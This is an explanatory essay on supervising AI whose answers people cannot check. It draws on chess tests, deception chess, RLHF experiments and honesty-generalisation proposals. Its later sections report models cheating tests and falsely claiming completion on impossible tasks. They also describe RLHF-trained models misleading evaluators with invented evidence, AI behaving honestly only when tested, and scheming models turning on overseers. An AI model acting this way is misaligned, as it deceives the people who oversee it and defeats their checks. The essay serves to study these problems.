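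Their 2023 tests of language models give another reason for caution. They asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, for the probability that it would not. The two should add up to 100 percent, but for 10.9 percent of the pairs the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. Telling GPT-4 to consider both versions of the question before answering reduced that share to 2.9 percent, but inconsistency between differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. Getting a model to pass one check may therefore do little to help it pass others, and nobody can write a check for every kind of mistake.

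### Later tests of engines and language models

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. A separate team had used it on Stockfish and reported many violations. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) reproduced those violations under the original conditions, in which Stockfish looked only ten half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and many of the positions were artificial. When the study instead used 21,000 positions from real games and let Stockfish look twenty half-moves ahead, violations became much rarer, and those with differences of more than 30 centipawns almost disappeared.

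They also traced the discrepancies to the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves. Rotating or reflecting the board changes that order, so a search that stops early may have explored different lines. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish put White 0.66 pawns ahead at a depth of twenty half-moves, but put Black 2.17 pawns ahead in the mirrored position. The evaluations agreed from a depth of about 25 half-moves. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the researchers always found a depth beyond which the violations stopped. They concluded that the discrepancies result from how engines search and are not a bug.

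This means that many violations come from too little computing time, which the amateur can fix by letting the engine run longer. Even then, the amateur can't tell whether the evaluation the engine settles on is right. Nor does this refute Fluri and colleagues, because at a depth of twenty half-moves, at least one of the two evaluations of Carlsen's position was badly wrong, whatever the cause.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran similar tests on six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five of the six answered without a reasoning stage. Each model evaluated 500 pawnless positions and the same positions with the board rotated 180 degrees. At most 10.6 percent of the pairs got evaluations within 300 centipawns (roughly the value of a knight or bishop) of each other. The models often rejected the rotated position as illegal instead of evaluating it.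 In 818 cases, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, which anyone who knows the rules could see was wrong because every position had exactly one king of each colour.

On Hu and colleagues' other four tests, which included colour swaps and a description of the position in words, the more consistent models were also more accurate, and the two rankings differed only in the order of the top two. Fluri and colleagues found no dependable link between consistency and playing strength in engines. Consistency may be a useful hint when models differ widely in ability and make many obvious mistakes, but six models are too few to establish that. Hu and colleagues measured accuracy against Stockfish at a depth of ten half-moves, which four titled players interviewed by Martin and colleagues all considered insufficient for any use.

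### Two games of deception chess

An amateur could also ask stronger players for advice, but some of them might lie. Zane (2023) organised an experiment on this through LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and reported the first game in *Deception Chess*. A weak player played a computer with advice from three stronger players. One adviser wanted the player to win, the other two wanted the player to lose, and the player didn't know who was who. The set-up resembles debate, a training method in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge, except that the advisers were people.

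In the first game, the player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers about 1500 to 1600. Zane estimated the computer's strength at 1200 to 1300. By the Elo formula, Alex would score about 0.09 points on average against the computer without help, and an adviser playing alone would score about 0.85. The four discussed the moves in a text chat for about two and a half hours, and Alex won.

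Alex won without working out whom to trust. At the end, Alex was 70 percent confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had planned to give good advice for most of the game and betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that the liar never got the chance. When the honest adviser recommended a queen move, the liar talked Alex out of it by claiming that the queen could get trapped. The liar thought this danger was invented, but engine analysis afterwards showed that the queen could have been trapped. Later the honest adviser suggested a winning sacrifice, and Alex rejected it because it looked suspicious.

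Alex found it much easier to compare the recommended moves than to think of good ones, and made better moves than usual. This fits the idea that evaluation is easier than generation, though Alex doubted it would hold with a larger gap in skill. Zane was somewhat encouraged but listed several weaknesses, including the small skill gap and the liars' mostly good advice.

The skill gap was wider in the second game, where the player was new to chess and the advisers were rated about 1900. The computer's official rating was 1400, which Zane considered inflated. The player lost by checkmate on move 34. The decisive mistake came when the player, worried about the clock, followed a liar's advice to capture a rook and lost the queen in return. The honest adviser had insisted that the capture was a horrible blunder. The player had also misread chess notation several times and thought there was only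 one liar.

Zane was worried that the liars had a greater advantage when the skill gap was wider. The advisers could not usefully discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles, and the honest adviser had no good way to show that his principles applied. Some readers thought the confusion over notation had spoiled the test. Another argued that people who take advice from a much more capable AI will be confused too, and that a fair test should include this.

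Zane organised no further games. One win in two games gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 99 percent for the chance of winning. The games also differed in almost everything, including the player, the advisers and the opponent, so they can't show that the wider gap caused the loss. No one played comparison games with three honest advisers or with none. The first game does show that a player can win without identifying the liars, at least when the liars misjudge both the position and the opponent.

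### Where chess is misleading

The consistency checks depend on chess's exact rules, under which a position without pawns or castling has the same value when rotated. Advice about a company's strategy has no equivalent version that must be judged the same way. Outside chess, Fluri and colleagues had to write related questions and check by hand, for example, that two wordings meant the same thing.

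A game also ends in a result that nobody disputes. Leela learned from the results of games against itself, so an amateur's inability to judge a quiet move did no harm to its training. When a language model learns from people's ratings of its medical advice, their inability to judge that advice does harm its training. Chess players can also replay the same position as often as they like, but a patient can't try two treatments from the same starting point.

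Finally, someone studying a chess player can usually check the player's moves with a stronger engine. Participants in deception chess used one to learn that the queen could have been trapped, and Hu and colleagues used one to score the language models. Stronger engines also provide the answers to chess puzzles, which researchers use as training data in experiments with weak teachers. The strongest engine can't be checked this way, so outside the tablebases its users have to judge its moves with weaker engines, more search or the results of its games.

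## What happens when people reward answers they cannot check?

When people can't check a model's answers, training it on their approval can make them like it more even as its answers become less accurate.

### Approval and correctness

Suppose a checker approves 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of plainly wrong ones. The same checker approves 80 percent of wrong answers that are polished, meaning that they are well written, confident and apparently backed by evidence. If a model is right with probability c, and the checker approves its correct answers with probability a and its wrong ones with probability f, then:

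approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Suppose raters approve 90 percent of correct answers, 30 percent of wrong answers from a plain model, and 80 percent of wrong answers from a polished one. A plain model that is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66 percent approval. A polished model that is right 50 percent of the time gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 85 percent. Training raises approval, so it favours the polished model even though that model is wrong more often. A polished model that was never right would still get 80 percent approval.

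People who rely on approved answers are also worse off with the polished model. About 47 percent of its approved answers are wrong, compared with about 18 percent of the plain model's. A developer who looks only at the approval rate will see it improve from 66 to 85 percent.

This checker still approves correct answers more often than polished wrong ones, 90 percent of the time compared with 80. Training therefore doesn't push the model towards falsehood as such, and a polished model that was right 60 percent of the time would get slightly more approval, at 86 percent. But the incentive to be right is now very weak, because ten more points of accuracy would raise the polished model's approval by only 1 point, compared with 6 for the plain model.

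The result depends on how often the checker approves the polished model's wrong answers. If it approved fewer than 42 percent of them, the plain model would do better.

### Random and systematic errors

Some checker mistakes don't have this effect. A checker who always works out the right verdict but accidentally records the wrong one 20 percent of the time would approve 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, whether or not they were polished. The plain model would get 56 percent approval and the polished one 50 percent, so the more accurate model would still lead. Without the accidents, the lead would be 10 points instead of 6. A developer could measure the smaller lead equally well by collecting nearly three times as many judgements.

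Collecting more judgements does not help when checkers are swayed by polish, just as more evaluators with the same camera view would not have helped with the robot hand. The reward model correctly learns that polish predicts approval, and the chatbot then learns to produce polish. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the chatbot aiming to deceive people. In a more extreme case, a model might learn to predict what its checkers would conclude and give that as its answer.

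### An experiment with evaluators short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has this effect on real people. They used two kinds of task with known right answers. In the first, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already established the right answer. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

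For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, the researchers rewarded any that passed the two simplest tests in the set, because people in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests.

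The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run it. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The table shows how training changed their verdicts. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

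| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from similar verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

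Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. In the first, readers judged the model's answers less accurately than chance after its training. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so neither group was getting lazy.

Both versions of the model made up evidence for wrong answers, but the original's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model invented convincing statistics, picked out misleading parts of the passage, and contradicted itself less. Readers who already lean towards an answer find selective quotation especially hard to notice. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so people relied on running a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed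 all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's program.

The programmers' verdicts also show that people's errors can be systematic, which makes agreement among checkers weak evidence that they are right. Two people's verdicts on the same programs had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, but people's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with whether the programs were correct. If people had erred independently, the correlation between two people's verdicts would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The actual correlation was much higher, probably because people ran similar simple tests and missed similar faults.

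For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. People with unlimited time had established the right answers about the passages, so the readers were limited more by time than by competence. The experiment didn't test how much it would have helped to give the readers more time or to use more skilled evaluators.

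### What went wrong in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the half of the experiment that used passages. They set out to build on the original code and at first got similar results, but then noticed that in each run the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

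The code had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. The reward models scored each argument with only the question and the two possible answers, not the passage. So the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and even when it did, the reward model couldn't have recognised it. In the formula, a and f were about equal for equally persuasive arguments, so correct answers earned no extra reward.

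They corrected this for the Chatbot Arena reward by giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason in writing before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage. Even with the short passages, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the choice of model or the way it answered.

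The forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned either choice, and that a developer would normally treat both as bugs.

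The reply has some merit, because real checkers sometimes judge an argument without reading its sources. But readers in the experiment had the passage for three minutes, while the reward model didn't have it at all. This made the training signal much worse than the human judgement it was meant to represent, so the experiment is poor evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people. The corrected version suggests that training on human preferences can improve accuracy considerably if the model can find the truth and the reward model has the evidence.

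Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups, and they didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. The programming result may hold up better. About a third of the programming problems were cut off, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. Even so, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They also agree that training on human feedback generally creates incentives to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid evaluators.

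### Impossible programming tasks

Recent models sometimes cheat or make false claims when they can't complete a task. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29 percent of attempts. Both figures come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model.

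The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reports Anthropic's results on tasks that had no honest solution. Anthropic counted how often each model tried to cheat, with and without an instruction not to.

| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
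| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* gives the same figures for the Opus models and Mythos Preview. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 2.5, which is consistent with 40 attempts per model. If so, the gap between 45 and 37.5 percent is only three attempts and could easily be chance. The drop from 45 to 12.5 percent for Opus 4.7 is too large to attribute to chance, so a simple instruction made a real difference. Models also cheat outside programming. According to *Reward Hacking*, Mythos Preview cheated on 13.3 percent of impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, compared with 24 percent for Opus 4.6.

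The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of attempts, up from 7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 10 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex. On Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions. The 29 percent isn't comparable to the 45 percent, which is the rate of attempts to cheat tests, on different tasks.

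Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a newer model, describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. Both can happen if a model declines fewer questions. For example, if a model goes from declining 30 out of 100 questions to declining 15, its right answers might rise from 50 to 60 and its wrong answers from 20 to 25.

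Testers chose tasks that no model could complete honestly, so these figures don't measure how often models cheat in everyday use. They also don't show that human approval caused the behaviour, because developers train models on programming tasks that a program scores as well. The testers could count the lies only because they knew the tasks were impossible. A customer who didn't know this might believe the work was done.

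### Where undetected errors collect

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, worry mainly about errors that nobody catches. They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Each generation of agents helps assess whether the next is safe to use. The researchers argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment even if no agent is attempting sabotage.

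Much of this research consists of fuzzy tasks. Some are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but people's judgement on others is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and decide how much it reveals about the powerful one. If they train agents on flawed judgements of such questions, the agents will learn the flaws.

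Review also changes which errors remain. Suppose a set of AI-written papers contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. That leaves five obvious errors and 45 subtle ones, so nine in ten of the remaining errors are subtle. Training the agents on the reviewers' verdicts increases this imbalance, because it teaches them to make fewer obvious errors but does little to reduce subtle ones. Human researchers learn from reviewers too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect training to shape AI research towards human approval more strongly.

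They also expect AI agents to make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file named "scheming_test.py". The model taking the test could see what it was for and behave accordingly. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. It is easy to correct once somebody notices it, but models may also pick up on much subtler clues that no reviewer would check. Eventually, some arguments may depend on concepts that people can't follow.

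Another problem is that evidence can look stronger than it is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming, but that all rest on the same assumption about how agents behave. Suppose that, if the assumption is true, each paper has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent. The chance that all ten do so is then about one in ten million. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that the assumption is false, and all ten papers would then clear any agent, the chance that all ten wrongly clear a scheming agent rises to about 5 percent. Further papers based on the same assumption can't reduce it.

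The numbers are only illustrative, but an assessment can be wrong in this way even if each paper is correct given its stated assumptions. AI agents may make such connections more common, because copies of the same model share their training and therefore many of their blind spots. Agents also produce more papers, so reviewers have more connections to find in less time.

### Can later results expose the errors?

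Science progresses even though scientists often make errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. An optimist could expect AI research to correct its errors in the same way, with later experiments and the behaviour of real systems exposing the ones reviewers missed.

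Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing has corrected many errors in science, but they argue that it works much better in fields like physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in fields like psychology. Their main objection is that if a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error, and the damage may be too great to allow a second attempt.

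The history of Wen and colleagues' experiment offers some support to each side. The paper passed peer review at a major conference, and other researchers cited it as an example of a model naturally learning to mislead people. Another team discovered the problems when it ran the code. Correction worked, but it took well over a year and depended on public code and known right answers. A safety assessment of a very capable AI may have no known right answer to compare with.

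The objection about timing is strongest if early systems give little warning of how later ones will fail. So far there has been some warning. Developers have caught models cheating on tests, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to spot because the models' intentions appear in their written reasoning. They worry that this won't hold for systems that surpass people. They present an argument about what could happen, without estimating how likely it is or measuring whether AI-written research contains more hidden errors than human research.

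They suggest two ways to find out. One team could have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers could also give agents questions from finished projects too recent to be in their training data, then compare the agents' conclusions with the known results.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that training on human approval is not enough for tasks that people judge badly. Developers would have to either improve those judgements, or train agents on related tasks that people can judge and rely on the agents to do equally well on the tasks people judge badly.

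## How is rewarding truthful answers on checkable tasks meant to help with harder ones?

A developer could reward a model for truthful answers that people can check, and then ask it about work that people can't check. Christiano (2021) describes a simple version in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Someone trains an AI to make money for them and to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired them $1,000. The training uses only questions that people can reliably answer. If the AI later buys a stock because talks between executives led it to expect a merger, its owner wants to hear about the talks and the merger when they ask.

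In general, the proposal works like this:

1. People collect questions whose answers they can establish, for instance by looking them up, running a program or waiting for the outcome.
2. The model states how probable each answer is. Training rewards it for being accurate and calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the claims it calls 70 percent likely turn out to be true.
3. When an AI produces something nobody can check, such as a chess move or a long program, people ask the trained model about it. They might ask "Does this move lose material?" or "Does this code do what I asked?"
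4. People reject the output if the answers are bad, or they use the answers to grade it and train the AI on the grades.

The AI that produces the work and the model that answers the questions may be the same system.

### Overseeing statements instead of actions

Someone who asks a model whether a program does what they wanted only has to understand the question and the answer, not judge the program. Evans and colleagues argue that statements are also easier to monitor than actions. An AI system might fly a swarm of drones, manage a city's power grid or choose what a billion people see in a news feed, and a monitor would need to understand each job to recognise a harmful action. Statements to people have to be in a language that people understand. Fairly simple software can find them, sort them by topic and compare some with trusted sources. That helps catch falsehoods that somebody already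 knows how to refute, but it doesn't make a claim about an advanced proof easier to judge. People would have to rely on the model's truthfulness for such claims.

People also have to choose the right questions. Evans and colleagues consider asking a model which action a person would most prefer if they could see the result and think about it for a long time. Developers could then train a system to take that action. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the question is vague and that a model may be unable to give a useful answer. Questions about an action's likely consequences are more concrete, but a model could mislead people by mentioning only the good consequences.

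Evans and colleagues suggest dealing with this by asking follow-up questions, a method they call truthfulness amplification. A user could ask, "Would I change my mind about this if I researched it for a day?" If the model had left out a serious side effect, the truthful answer would be yes. The method works only if the model is willing to answer such questions and answers them truthfully.

Using the answers as a reward is riskier than using them to reject outputs. Suppose the trained model wrongly approves 2 percent of faulty programs. Someone who asks it about a single faulty program has a 2 percent chance of being misled. But an AI in training may write thousands of faulty programs, and the reward will reinforce whatever the wrongly approved ones have in common. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (Leike, 2023) discusses reward models trained on human judgements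 that are less accurate than the models' own could be. Leike says his team had not yet studied how well such models hold up when an AI is trained against them, and calls this an important question.

### A score for stated probabilities

Rewarding calibrated answers requires a score that is highest, on average, when the model states the probability it believes. Let r be the stated probability that a claim is true, and let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The quadratic score has the required property:

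score = 1 − (r − y)²

Suppose a model is 70 percent confident that a claim is true. If it reports 0.7, it scores 0.91 when the claim is true and 0.51 when it is false, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51, or 0.79. If it reports 1, it scores 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, for an expected score of 0.70. Excessive caution also lowers the expected score, to 0.75 if the model reports 0.5.

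In general, a model that believes a claim with probability p and states r expects a score of:

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the model's answer, and it is zero when r equals p. The penalty for misstating a probability grows with the square of the error, so overstating it by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.01, while overstating it by 0.3 adds 0.09.

Squaring the distance between r and y is essential. If the developer subtracted the plain distance, the model in the example would get an expected reward of 0.58 for reporting 0.7 and 0.70 for reporting 1. Training would then push it to report 1 for any claim to which it assigned a probability above 0.5.

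Because of the p(1 − p) term, a model can expect a higher score when it knows more. A model that has no idea whether a claim is true can expect at most 0.75, while one that is justifiably 95 percent sure can expect about 0.95. A model that honestly reports a false belief still loses points.

### Random checks under a cost limit

Suppose a developer can afford to check only a share c of the answers, picked at random after the model has given them, and every unchecked answer earns the same fixed reward u. The model's expected reward is then:

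c × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²] + (1 − c) × u

The best answer is still r = p for any c above zero, but the incentive to give it is weaker when c is small. If the developer checks 1 percent of answers, a model that claims certainty about something it thinks is 70 percent likely lowers its average score by only 0.0009 instead of 0.09. Multiplying the score of each checked answer by 100 restores the original penalty, but the rewards then vary more and the model needs more training to learn from them.

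*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* applies the same principle to forbidden actions that are hard to recognise. It recommends a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, and quotes Jeremy Bentham's view that a punishment must be larger the less certain it is. If a forbidden action gains the model 1 point and the developer detects it one time in 1,000, a penalty of more than 1,000 points makes the action's expected reward negative. But this depends on a low rate of false alarms. If the developer also wrongly flags one permitted action in 1,000, both kinds of action have the same expected penalty, and the forbidden one still has the higher expected reward.

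It is also important that all unchecked answers earn the same reward. Suppose instead that readers rate the unchecked answers and prefer confident ones, so that each earns a reward equal to the probability it states. A model that believes a claim is 70 percent likely will then do best by claiming certainty, unless the developer checks more than 62.5 percent of answers. Even if the developer checks 80 percent, the model does best by stating a probability of 82.5 percent.

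The model must also not be able to influence whether the developer checks an answer. If the developer checks only confident answers and gives all others a reward of 1, the model will do best by never sounding confident.

### No checks under a competence limit

When no available checker can assess a question, c is zero, so the model's expected reward is u whatever it answers, and no multiplier changes that. Checking easier questions doesn't change it either if the model can distinguish them from harder ones. Two models that give the same answers to every checkable question earn the same reward, even if one of them lies about everything else.

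The model's answers to hard questions therefore depend entirely on how it generalises from the easy ones. Anthropic points out that honesty matters most where people can't easily check it, so its researchers test honesty techniques that use no task-specific supervision.

### From solved endgames to middlegames

In chess, tablebases can supply the answers for training. An amateur could show a model an endgame with at most seven pieces and ask, "How likely is it that White wins with best play?" If the model outputs 0.9 and the tablebase shows a draw, the answer scores 0.19. After many thousands of such positions, the model should output accurate probabilities for endgames.

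Now the amateur turns to a middlegame with 28 pieces, in which a strong engine recommends moving White's king into the corner. The amateur asks the trained model how likely White is to win with best play, before and after the move. If the answer drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the amateur rejects the move. No tablebase covers the position, so nobody scores these answers. If the model is as truthful about middlegames as it learned to be about endgames, the amateur can catch a bad move without understanding it.

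This could fail because the model knows too little about middlegames. Moving the king to the centre is often good in an endgame, but in a middlegame the king could get checkmated there. A model that had only seen endgames might confidently recommend the move in a middlegame, and it would be honest but wrong. The proposal is meant for a model that already understands middlegames, perhaps because it has played millions of games against itself. Such a model only has to learn to report what it knows, but it might still fail to do so.

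The amateur can test part of this by training the model on positions with up to five pieces and testing it on positions with six or seven. It would be encouraging if accuracy hardly fell, although going to 28 pieces is a much bigger step. They could also test the model on middlegames with a short forced mate, but those positions are unusually easy to settle, so success there would be weak evidence about quiet king moves.

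### Four premises

The case for trusting the model's answers to hard questions has four premises:

1. The model knows the answer to the hard question.
2. Truthfulness is a single trait that covers all topics, and not a separate habit for each.
3. Rewarding truthful answers to easy questions is enough to teach this trait.
4. Nothing about hard questions makes the model answer them in a different way.

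If all four premises are true, the model will answer truthfully. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent.

A system can do something well without knowing the answer to a question about it. A chess engine may choose good moves because of patterns in its network that don't correspond to anything an amateur would ask about. Evans and colleagues discuss this problem for AI systems that pretend to share people's goals until they can seize power. They would like to ask a system whether it would ever knowingly do something its user would disapprove of if the user knew the facts. A system that was pretending should arguably know that the answer is yes, but they say it is unclear whether this holds for a system with many interacting parts and limited insight into itself. A calibrated model that doesn't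 know the answer should say something like 50 percent, which would be unhelpful, though not misleading.

**Is truthfulness one trait?** Christiano hopes that there is a simple way to translate an AI's picture of the world into words, and that training will find it. A model trained to answer questions about politics, biology and code could learn to say what it believes is true, instead of learning a different rule for each subject. Evans and colleagues didn't expect the models of 2021 to manage this. They thought a model trained mainly on scholarly questions about politics might stop being truthful in a heated Twitter debate or on number theory. They attributed this to the models' limited sophistication and expected more advanced models to have a better grasp of truth and evidence. Researchers have since tested directly whether honesty carries over.

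Leike accepts that people's answers to the training questions may be less accurate than the model's own could be. He hopes the model will learn the concept of truth from these answers without also learning their mistakes. But a model could do equally well in training by predicting what its checkers would say. Well-chosen questions can discourage some other shortcuts, such as repeating popular beliefs. Evans and colleagues report that GPT-3 said smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Including such questions in training would penalise a model for repeating popular beliefs, but not for repeating the beliefs of well-informed checkers.

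**Do hard questions change the model's behaviour?** A very capable model could probably tell when a question was beyond its checkers. Leike calls relying on a model's answers to such questions a "leap of faith on generalization", even if the method has worked well in other settings. He writes that superhuman models should understand when people are taking this leap, so that would be a natural moment for the models to turn on them. He would prefer not to take the leap, and suggests using generalisation for other purposes, such as testing a model trained by another method. He also recommends checking in many different ways whether a model's claims are consistent. A model that passed every check would have to be either truthful or an extremely consistent liar.

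In his 2024 talk, Leike argued more hopefully that if a model puts all its ability into its assigned task, it has none left for plotting. He conceded that a model might work normally almost all the time and act against people only on rare occasions, but it would then have to spend some effort on every task deciding whether to act against them.

Developers could also create such a trigger deliberately. Evans and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company sold diesel cars that reduced their emissions during tests. A developer might similarly build an AI that told the truth when tested but lied when lying would greatly benefit the developer.

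Experts disagreed about the strategy when Christiano wrote about it in 2021. His impression was that a large share of the machine learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected to find a way to get smart models to report their beliefs honestly. Many alignment researchers were very sceptical. Christiano had mostly avoided the strategy because he feared that the model would learn to give whatever answers scored well. A month later, in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, he called for experiments to test this.

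A sceptical commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* was hopeful for a different reason, suggesting that there may be few or no decisions that people can never get right, and that a model can help with the difficult ones by doing work people can supervise, such as summarising the main arguments. This could be useful even if the model's truthfulness didn't extend to anything people couldn't check. The amateur would still have to make the final judgement about the king move, and might get it wrong.

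### Rewarding communication between AI systems

Evans and colleagues also suggest a way to reward truthfulness on subjects that people don't understand. Developers could set tasks in which AI systems have to communicate complex ideas to each other, and reward them for succeeding. For example, in a simulated chemical plant, one system could read the instruments while another, which can't see them, operates the valves. Both earn a reward when the plant runs well. If the first system sends false readings, the second makes mistakes, so training favours accurate messages without anyone having to judge the messages themselves.

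Proponents compare rewarding truthful answers on checkable tasks to training game-playing systems against copies of themselves. Developers reward those systems only for winning, but the systems also learn to recognise useful features of the game and to coordinate with one another. The method should work best when the systems have the same interests. In a negotiation, for example, where their interests differ, each might earn more reward by misleading the other.

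A message can also help the other system without being true in ordinary English. The two systems in the chemical plant might come to use "tank three is cold" to mean that tank three is overheating. The plant would run well, but an engineer reading the messages would be misled. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that systems trained on such tasks may also need direct rewards for truthful statements to people in order to be truthful outside the original task. They suggest that AI systems could gradually take over some of the evaluation of those statements. Without such help, people would still have to trust that a model trained to tell another machine the truth would also tell them the truth.

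### How often would a truthful model be wrong?

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton (2022), then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed that researchers practise on language models before they face more dangerous systems. The models should be as useful as the best available ones but rarely state what he and Evans and colleagues call negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system should have recognised as likely to be false. This standard distinguishes a model that lacks knowledge from one that fails to report what it knows. For example, a weak chess program makes an ordinary mistake if it misjudges a difficult middlegame, but it states a negligent falsehood if it can see a checkmate and reports that there is none.

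Hilton suggested two targets, which he said might need revising. First, in ordinary use, 99.9 percent of the model's unhedged claims should be free of negligent falsehoods. Second, 90 percent of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should be unable to make it state a negligent falsehood within ten exchanges. If errors were independent, a model that just met the first target would include at least one negligent falsehood in about 2 percent of answers containing 20 claims and in more than half of reports containing 1,000 claims.

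He thought researchers could reach these targets without any fundamental new insight. He thought human judgements would probably make models much more truthful, but he already saw signs of trouble in WebGPT, a model he had worked on that looked up information on the web. He expected to need debate between AI systems and adversarial training, in which researchers find questions that provoke falsehoods and train the model to answer them better.

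Hilton also discussed the objection that work on truthfulness might neglect the hardest parts of alignment, which he thought was a reasonable concern. Another objection was that, because truthful models are commercially valuable, the research might duplicate what companies would do anyway or attract more investment in powerful AI. A third was that models like WebGPT have some access to the outside world, which could be dangerous. Hilton thought this last objection was weak, because restricting access would make models much safer only if the restrictions were very tight.

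A commenter was more worried that people would misread a high score. A model might answer 98 percent of questions honestly only because they resembled its training examples. People might then conclude that they had solved 98 percent of the problem, when almost all of it lay in the remaining 2 percent. Hilton agreed that the value of the work could depend on avoiding such mistakes, and pointed to adversarial training as a way of finding harder questions. The commenter replied that more labelled examples only extend the range of the model's training, and don't show what it will do beyond that range, where nobody can supply labels.

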